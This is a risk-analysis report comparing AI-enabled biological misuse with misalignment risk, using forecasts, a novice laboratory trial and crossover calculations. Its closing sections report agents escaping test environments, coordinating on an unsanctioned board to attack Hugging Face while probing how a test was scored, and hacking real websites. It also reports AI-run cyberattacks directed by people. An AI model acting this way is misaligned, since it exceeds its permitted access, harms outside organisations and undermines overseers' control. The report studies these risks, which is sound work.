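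Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. Righetti's model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year if the only change is that 10% of science graduates can make a virus, and fewer than 33,000 if the only change is that one graduate in a million would try. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000. This could matter if AI makes biological attacks more attractive by making them easier, which Righetti thinks is plausible.

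Righetti estimates that help with finding viruses would make epidemics only slightly more frequent but nearly quadruple the expected deaths, because a new virus could be much deadlier. The harm from misuse can therefore keep growing after its hazard rate has nearly levelled off, which would delay when misalignment overtakes misuse in expected harm.

The median risk estimate among all eleven reviewers was 0.1% a year without dangerous AI help and 0.6% with coaching. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, which probably drew their answers towards his. His own range for the coaching scenario spans nearly a hundredfold. Much of that comes from uncertainty about how many people would want to start an epidemic, which better tests of AI wouldn't resolve.

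Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk, because it leaves out states and larger terrorist groups. In his model, an epidemic that takes off kills about 2.5 million people. This is far less severe than extinction, so a 1% annual risk of such an epidemic is not comparable with 1% on Redwood Research's scale.

### Dates for the dangerous abilities

The LessWrong forecast of biological capabilities, written in the second half of 2025, gives median dates for four thresholds.

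| AI can substantially help | Median date |
|---|---|
| Experts to obtain and use known pathogens | Already passed |
| Novices to do the same | Late 2025 |
| Experts to develop new biological threats | Late 2026 |
| Novices to develop new biological threats | Early 2028 |

The author based the first two dates mainly on tests of existing models. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 already gave such help.

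The third date is extrapolated from data by the research organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working hours, that an AI can complete 50% of the time. From the trend since early 2024, the author expected that length to reach eight hours around April 2026. Completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time would require the length to double about twice more, which would take until December. The author thought an AI this reliable could do much of an expert's research.

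This is the weakest step in the forecast, because skill at software may not carry over to biology. The author expected novices to become able to develop new threats shortly before AGI, and dated that ability from a median AGI forecast of 2028. If AGI arrives later, so will this kind of misuse and much of the misalignment risk.

The forecast gives no yearly probability of an attack. Combining it with the surveys would give one, but the result depends on what counts as reaching a threshold. For example, an AI might answer a virologist's questions better than another virologist could, but be little help to a beginner doing lab work.

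### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

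The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial for much higher success rates. With so few people finishing, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. It is much better evidence against a large benefit. The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, which would have been about 21 people instead of four.

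There were also signs that the LLMs helped a little. In growing human cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

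Novices do much better with LLMs on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds, and the gain in accuracy is closer to 3.5 times. On one test, which used long-form virology questions, novices with and without LLMs scored about the same.

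The participants' experience in the laboratory suggests why the results differ. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. During the trial, participants with LLMs came to see the models as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

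### What the null result does to the misuse figures

Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after telling them the trial's result. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The change is small for such a surprising result, but reasonable, because most of the 0.3% probably never depended on novices with chatbots. It includes accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills. The trial matters more for the higher figures that assume a dangerous AI ability. Models had met the condition for the 1.5%, a written test. The condition for the 1.25% was helping half of non-experts make influenza, and the trial gives no sign that models were close to that. For the models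 of mid-2025, a yearly risk near the baseline now looks better supported than 1.5%.

Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had set a threshold of a ten-percentage-point gain for his coaching scenario. The trial's best estimate is a loss of 1.4 points. If the internet group's success rate is treated as exact, the top of the 95% range is a gain of about 10.7 points, so it is unlikely, but not impossible, that these models had reached his threshold. The comparison is rough because his threshold is for science graduates making influenza from start to finish over three months.

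Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat with newer models found higher success rates. The median risk would be 0.7% a year if 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the participants did. The earlier panel gave a similar figure, 1.25%, for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza. This agreement makes an estimate of about 1.3% for widespread amateur ability somewhat more credible.

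The forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the LLM group was 7% if the experiment were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. By this report's linear interpolation between their answers, 11% would correspond to a risk of about 0.4% a year. But forecasters have a poor record here. They expected AI to match virologists on written tests years later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did.

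Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back, and novices may become better at using AI. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and let them practise the steps separately. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and carry out the whole process.

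A trial of novices also can't measure the danger from people who already have some training. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios and scored 0.64 out of 1 with an AI's help and 0.37 without it. None of the plans was fully workable, and the test took place on paper. Researchers would learn more about the early part of the misuse risk from a similar laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who need less help and would probably be the first people AI made dangerous.

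## How AI timelines move the crossover

The published misuse figures give a risk per year, while Redwood Research's misalignment figures give a risk per level of AI ability. Comparing them requires knowing how long AI spends at each level, which depends on how fast AI improves. No source has published such a comparison, so the crossovers below are this report's own calculations.

### A worked example

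The example bases its misuse risk on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. AI's success on the virology test raised the median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the example treats the increase of 1.2 percentage points as the risk that AI adds.

For misalignment, it uses the estimates by Redwood Research for AIs at three levels. Suppose AI stays near each level for D years. Misuse risk builds up with time, so it comes to about 1.2% × D for the stage. The example treats misalignment as a step hazard, which means that a stage carries the same risk r however long it lasts. Misalignment is then the larger risk when

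r > 1.2% × D, or equivalently D < r / 1.2%.

| AI ability | Misalignment risk r | Misalignment is larger if the stage lasts less than |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research 3x | 0.25% | 2.5 months |
| Speeds up AI research 10x | 5% | 4.2 years |
| Just able to automate AI research fully | 25% | 21 years |

Misuse is the larger risk at a multiplier of 3 unless AI is improving extremely fast, and misalignment is the larger risk at full automation unless progress almost stops. For any stage length between 2.5 months and 4.2 years, the crossover falls at a multiplier between 3 and 10.

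Finding where requires an assumption about how the risk rises in between. If it follows a straight line when both risk and multiplier are on logarithmic scales, the risk at a multiplier of m is

r(m) = 0.25% × (m/3)^2.49.

The exponent is ln 20 / ln(10/3), because the risk rises 20-fold while the multiplier rises 3.3-fold. Setting r(m) equal to 1.2% × D gives a crossover at m = 3 × (4.8D)^0.40.

Redwood Research doesn't give a width for each level, so the example also has to assume one. It defines one stage as the time the multiplier takes to climb from 3 to 10, assuming it grows by a constant percentage each month.

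| Time to climb from 3x to 10x | Crossover multiplier | Time from reaching 3x to the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.3 | 2 months |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 7.4 | 18 months |
| 4 years | 9.8 | almost 4 years |

Slower progress delays the crossover in two ways. AI takes longer to reach any given level, and the crossover moves to a higher level because misuse has had more time to build up. Each doubling of the time AI takes to reach a given level raises the crossover multiplier by about a third and roughly triples the time until the crossover.

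The misuse hazard is 1.2% a year in every row, so slower progress doesn't make misuse more dangerous. It lowers the yearly misalignment risk by spreading the same step risk over more time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the pace of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

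In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 3x in January 2027 to 10x in June. When the rise takes five months, the crossover comes at about 4x, which the scenario reaches in March. That is half a year before the September date implied by the scenario's events, mainly because Redwood Research allows for some chance of serious misalignment at levels where the scenario's models are not yet hostile.

### Weighting by severity

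Most people would consider an AI takeover worse than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, but the example so far has weighted a 1% equivalent chance of takeover the same as a 1% chance of the epidemic. If takeover is w times as bad as the epidemic, misalignment has the higher expected harm when w × r > 1.2% × D.

| How many times worse takeover is | Crossover, 6-month climb | Crossover, 1-year climb | Crossover, 2-year climb |
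|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3x | 5.6x | 7.4x |
| 3 | 2.7x | 3.6x | 4.8x |
| 10 | 1.7x | 2.2x | 3.0x |
| 30 | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.9x |

The values below 3x extend the line past Redwood Research's lowest estimate, so they show only that the crossover comes early. The line can't extend indefinitely, because with a weight of 100 and a one-year climb, the formula gives a multiplier below 1, which would mean that the crossover came when AI was still slowing research down.

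However, a weight of 100 is not extreme. Righetti estimates that AI coaching for lone attackers would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If takeover killed all 8 billion people, the 0.25% chance of it at 3x would amount to 20 million expected deaths, or about 1,700 years of AI-coached attacks. Takeover might not kill everyone, though. If it were as bad as 80 million deaths, the same chance would be equivalent to 200,000 expected deaths, or about 17 years of attacks. If AI also helps attackers find new viruses, Righetti's estimate rises to about 50,000 deaths a year, and the 17 years falls to four.

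On these numbers, misalignment already has a higher expected harm than misuse when AI reaches 3x, whether progress is fast or fairly slow. Timelines mainly affect when AI reaches 3x. But someone who compares unweighted hazard rates could think misuse remains the larger risk for years after that.

The severity comparison depends on the accuracy of the misuse figure, and Righetti leaves out states and larger terrorist groups, which might cause much deadlier epidemics. If one in a hundred of the epidemics in the expert survey were as bad as takeover, the weight could be at most 100, even if the rest were counted as harmless.

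### How much the assumptions matter

The units in the example don't quite match, because Redwood Research's percentages are already weighted by severity. Its 0.25% could consist of a 0.1% chance of takeover and a 15% chance of an outcome a hundredth as bad. The probability of some misalignment catastrophe would then be about 15%, and comparing probabilities alone would put the crossover below 3x.

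The table below changes one other assumption at a time, for a one-year climb and without severity weights.

| Change to the example | Crossover multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| AI adds 0.9 points a year to biological risk, as in Righetti's coaching scenario | 5.0 |
| AI adds 0.5 points a year | 4.0 |
| Strong safeguards against misuse leave 0.1 points a year | About 2 |
| Developers remove nine tenths of misalignment risk but no misuse risk | Between 10 and full automation |
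| All AI misuse together is five times the biological part | Just above 10 |
| Misuse risk rises in proportion to the multiplier | 8.6 |

The 0.5-point figure is the difference between two forecasts by Parry and colleagues' panel. After the laboratory trial, the panel forecast 0.2% a year, rising to 0.7% if a quarter of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial. If models gave beginners less help than that, the crossover would come earlier still.

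Safeguards affect the crossover more than the choice of survey does. The 0.1-point figure assumes the full set of safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, while Redwood Research's estimates assume none. If safeguards removed 90% of each risk, the crossover would return to 5.6x.

The example also covers only biological misuse. It omits cyberattacks, for instance, which could become catastrophic without anyone building a laboratory. Biology may not be the largest kind of misuse risk, either. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament thought biological risk less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. Those forecasts don't isolate what AI adds to the risk, so the fivefold figure in the table is only an illustration.

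Misuse risk probably doesn't stay constant either. The survey's 1.5% applies to an ability that AI has already demonstrated on a written test, and an AI that speeds up research tenfold would presumably be more useful to an attacker than one that speeds it up threefold. This would tend to make the crossover later. Defences might also improve, for example through faster vaccine design, which would tend to make it earlier.

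The example's main conclusion about timelines depends on treating misalignment as a step hazard, where all the risk comes from moving to a new level. Risk may also build up the longer a company uses a misaligned model, because the model has more opportunities to cause harm. Suppose half of the risk at each level comes from moving to that level and half builds up over time, with the total matching Redwood Research's estimate after one year. The crossover then falls between 4.8x for a six-month climb and 6.3x for a two-year climb, a much narrower range than the step hazard's 4.3x to 7.4x. If all the risk builds up over time, slower progress delays the crossover's date but doesn't change its level.

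The crossover also depends on how wide a range of capabilities each level covers. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is the best model for only two months, during which misuse would add 0.2% risk. If Redwood Research's 0.25% estimate for misalignment applies to Agent-2 alone, rather than to the whole rise towards 10x, misalignment risk is already slightly larger than misuse risk at 3x.

### What the multiplier was in late 2026

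Dating the crossover also requires knowing how much AI is speeding up research now. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

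Anthropic staff reported a much larger benefit, saying its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from interviews and informal polls, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even accurate answers could be compatible with METR's estimate, because research also has to wait for experiments and computing power, so the company need not progress 12 times as fast.

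Using the wrong multiplier would badly distort the estimated crossover. In the basic example, misalignment risk would already exceed misuse risk at 12x, unless AI remained near that level for several years. At 2x, misalignment risk would still be well short of overtaking misuse risk.

METR's result is harder to convert to the multiplier in AI 2027, which covers only the algorithmic half of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report that AI alone makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If the other half continues at its old pace, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7.

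However, Lifland and colleagues also say that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x is five months ahead of the scenario. Five months after November 2026 is April 2027, when the scenario's multiplier is between 4 and 10. By the scenario's timetable, Anthropic could therefore have been close to the crossover or past it in November, although the simple average implies that it had not yet reached 3x.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The speed-up also doesn't directly measure danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

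### How the forecast dates moved

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, publishes dated forecasts of when AI will automate its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI ability had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and other authors' medians were as late as the early 2030s. Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for fast progress.

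In 2026 the AI Futures Project often used a milestone called the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

One reason for the change was that the fast growth in METR's measure of task length since 2024 had continued with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks that an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. A forecast can therefore move because AI improves faster or because the forecaster lowers the required level of ability.

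*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that relies less on task length. The method starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimate is about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys of Anthropic employees suggested, the same calculation gives November 2027.

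The authors also compared real progress with AI 2027. They expected an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at about 60%. Either date implies that the automated coder arrives near the end of 2026 in the scenario, just before the multiplier reaches 3. Forecasts for the automated coder can therefore be used to estimate when the multiplier will reach 3, although a 20-fold speed-up in coding is a different measure.

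The last step is to estimate how long the climb from 3x to 10x takes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median times from full coding automation to superintelligence of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. In AI 2027, the climb takes five months of a one-year takeoff. At the same proportion, it would take about five months on Kokotajlo's forecast and ten on Lifland's. The unweighted crossover then comes about one month after the automated coder on Kokotajlo's forecast and about five months after it on Lifland's.

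| Forecast | Automated coder | Crossover, calculated here |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Around the end of 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, around the start of 2026 | Early 2032 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Late 2030 |
| 75% of AI 2027's pace, August 2026 | Mid-2027 | Late summer 2027 |
| 60% of AI 2027's pace, August 2026 | Early 2028 | Spring 2028 |

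The two forecasters' April revisions moved their calculated crossovers by about a year and a half, although nobody's estimate of either risk changed. At the beginning of the year, their crossovers were about two and a half years apart. Most of that gap came from when they expected an automated coder, and a few months from how fast they expected AI to improve after that.

Their medians also don't show how late an automated coder might arrive. In August, Brendan Halstead, another author, gave a 60% probability that one would arrive by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance of a later date. If the automated coder arrived in 2035 and the climb to 10x took four years, the calculated crossover would be near the end of 2038.

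### The November revision

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward again. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. The update acknowledges that it was written quickly and might contain modelling errors, but says these are unlikely to affect its main conclusions.

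They tried several methods, most of which point to 2027.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much more each gain in general ability speeds up AI research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
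| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because several use Anthropic's data and the first depends directly on the 1.7x estimate. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five separate forecasts would be. The first method also gives a later date if its model must match an acceleration of only 1.2x in May, since that implies a slower rise than the model usually needs to reach 1.7x by November.

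A superhuman AI researcher roughly corresponds to Redwood Research's level of full automation, though people might still add something to its work. At that level, misalignment risk would exceed misuse risk even if the stage lasted many years. So if the November forecasts are right, the calculated crossover comes before the end of 2027, possibly within months of the update.

The crossover date implied by AI 2027 has moved by a similar amount. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable parts of AI progress were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. Counting from April 2025, that pace moves the crossover from September 2027 to about the end of 2028. They expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly later, which would delay the crossover to around late 2029. By July, the estimated pace was closer to 75%, which gives mid-2028. If AI development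 is now five months ahead of the scenario, the date becomes April 2027.

That last date rests only on how much AI speeds up research. In August, reality was either behind the story or hard to compare with it on other measures, including the largest Chinese project's access to computing power and the public's interest in AI. Relying on a single early signal could place the crossover too soon, although research speed is the measure most relevant to Redwood Research's estimates.

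All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made this explicit after its authors realised they had not treated the question consistently. A pause would change which risk is larger, as well as the dates. If developers stopped at 4x, the worked example gives a misalignment risk of about 0.5% for that stage. Misuse adds 1.2% a year, so it would add as much in five months and would be the larger risk in any longer pause. Misuse would add risk at the same rate if progress continued, so this is not an argument against pausing.

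Fast progress could also raise the yearly misuse risk, which the example keeps constant. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. Companies would have less time to improve their security before they had something much more valuable to protect. The higher misuse risk would delay the crossover somewhat, although misalignment risk would also rise if the thieves used the model to build AI they couldn't control.

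### The estimates compared

None of the sources gives a crossover date, so the table shows what each one implies or this report's calculation from it. The table lists no crossover for sources that give only when a risk begins or how large one danger is.

| Estimate | Crossover | Scale | Main assumption | Effect of timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | None. AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics over the century | A century | Pandemics stand in for misuse | His totals fit both early and late crossovers |
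| Carlsmith, 2021 | None. He estimates only misalignment | Risk by 2070 | Six premises about power-seeking AI | Later arrival lowers the total by 2070 |
| Superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Calculated here: AI passes engineered pathogens around 2033–2040 | Calendar years | Pathogen risk builds up evenly, and AI risk includes some misuse | Earlier AI brings the date forward |
| Karnofsky's nearcasts, 2022 | Implied: misalignment first, then misuse once AI is aligned | Phases of development | A company is about a year from transformative AI | A slower approach leaves room for misuse to come first |
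| LessWrong essay on harm on command, 2022 | None. Misuse begins earlier | Capability | Progress is gradual and access spreads | The gap is weeks if progress is fast, years if it is slow |
| Amodei's Senate testimony, 2023 | None. Catastrophic misuse begins in 2025–2026 and autonomous AI may follow soon after | Calendar years | Developers lack adequate safeguards | Faster progress brings both dangers forward |
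| Anthropic's first scaling policy, 2023 | Implied: some way into ASL-4 or above it | Capability | Weaker models could not survive outside human control | The level is fixed, so only the date moves |
| Anthropic's second scaling policy, 2024 | None. It implies an earlier onset for misuse | Capability | Weapons skills arrive before automated research | Uneven progress could reverse the order |
| Bowman's checklist, 2024 | None. Misalignment becomes a high-stakes problem as AI becomes transformative | Capability | Developers then rely on AI for safety research | Faster progress leaves less time to prepare |
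| *AI 2027* | Implied: September 2027. In the slowdown ending, misuse of OpenBrain's models leads again by early 2028 | Dates, and a multiplier between 25 and 50 | Training on long tasks produces hidden goals | Mid-2028 at 75% of its pace, end of 2028 at 65% |
| LessWrong forecast of biological abilities, 2025 | None. Novices get substantial help with known pathogens in late 2025 and with new ones in early 2028 | Calendar years | Progress in software carries over to biology | Later AGI delays the last date |
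| Redwood Research with the Forecasting Research Institute | Calculated here: 4.3x–7.4x unweighted, or 3x and below if takeover is at least ten times as bad | Capability | AI adds 1.2 points a year to biological risk, and misalignment is a step hazard | Doubling the climb time raises the level by a third |

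## The forecasts set against events, 2026

Amodei forecast in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological misuse within two to three years. This forecast is the easiest to check because the period it covered ended in July 2026. Developers' own statements mostly support him on capability. The biological cases on record include suspicious research and an alleged plot, but no attack.

### Biological misuse

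In May 2025, two months before the window opened, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards mainly protect against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

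Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and thought that, without safeguards, it could also significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

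These verdicts depend on the wording of the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, while acknowledging that its models may already give relevant attackers significant help. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to say that a model had crossed the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

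Amodei had predicted that AI could fill in all the missing steps, a stronger claim than that it would help significantly. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices, which counts against his prediction for the start of its window. SecureBio and RAND have since analysed transcripts from the trial. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, since developers can probably reduce wrong advice more easily than a chatbot can teach someone to handle cells.

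The recorded cases mostly involve people who already have the relevant skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic banned them but could not say that they intended harm. The same kind of work can lead to a vaccine, and some of the scientists may have had legitimate aims. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

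An alleged plot in India is closer to what Amodei feared. Police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn how to make the poison ricin. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped. The experts cited in the article regard organisations that already have laboratories as the more immediate danger, whereas both Amodei and Anthropic's first policy had concentrated on people without specialised knowledge.

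The lack of an attack doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which applied only if nobody added appropriate safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally went without some of its own safeguards, its biological filters, on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search every message they had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

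This is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If one person in a million would try to start an epidemic, a group of 50,000 would contain 0.05 such people on average, so a search would probably find none even if the models were very dangerous. The failure is stronger evidence of gaps in the safeguards. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, and Anthropic's February assessment of biological risk had not covered these platforms. The company has since corrected that assessment from "very low" to "low".

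### Attacks that people directed

There is much more evidence of misuse in hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote and retested it until it escaped detection. A human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

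Criminals used similar methods. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data extortion, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who is behind it.

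People also used Claude to build surveillance systems and conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen had several copies of Claude write and review rocket guidance software, then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, these people already had relevant expertise and hardware, so they needed less from the AI.

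The order of events fits what Scott Alexander expected in his comments on *AI 2027*, that AI hacking would cause alarm before AI bioterrorism did. None of these events was a catastrophe by the standard in Anthropic's first policy, which was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The record is also a poor guide to what the strongest models could do for attackers. Except in one case, where someone copied a model's abilities, the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These cases therefore show the residual risk from models somewhat weaker than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards.

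### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

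OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. thezvi (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed until the review. The Next Web mentions other cases, including an Anthropic model that escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher, and two more OpenAI models that escaped theirs.

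Whether these cases are misalignment depends on what the models knew. If a model told to attack something in a hacking test attacks a real website that it believes is part of the exercise, Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake, but attacking a site it knows is outside the test is misalignment. The Hugging Face attack looks more like misalignment, since the agents targeted the test itself and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

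The harm in that case was mostly incidental. The agents attacked an outside company while pursuing another goal, and thezvi says the events also corrupted part of OpenAI's training process. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, by contrast, plots deliberately. The case supports a less dramatic version of the same worry, that a model rewarded in training for completing tasks will disregard limits that get in the way.

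In biology, by contrast, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has, on its own initiative, started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or made a dangerous organism. Misaligned agents have so far caused harm where they could act entirely through computers.

### What incident counts can show

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and its later review of test records found three intrusions by its own models. The two counts are not comparable measures of danger, because a ban can follow an attempt that harmed nobody, while each intrusion affected a real organisation. Misuse also has more opportunities to occur, since far more people use Claude than run hacking tests on it.

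Another problem with public databases is what they count as an incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, has an entry headed *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which records the publication of a risk assessment. Such a count goes up if companies disclose more, even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic's three intrusions would not be on record if the company had not searched for them. A misaligned model that was good at hiding its actions would produce fewer recorded incidents than a clumsy one.

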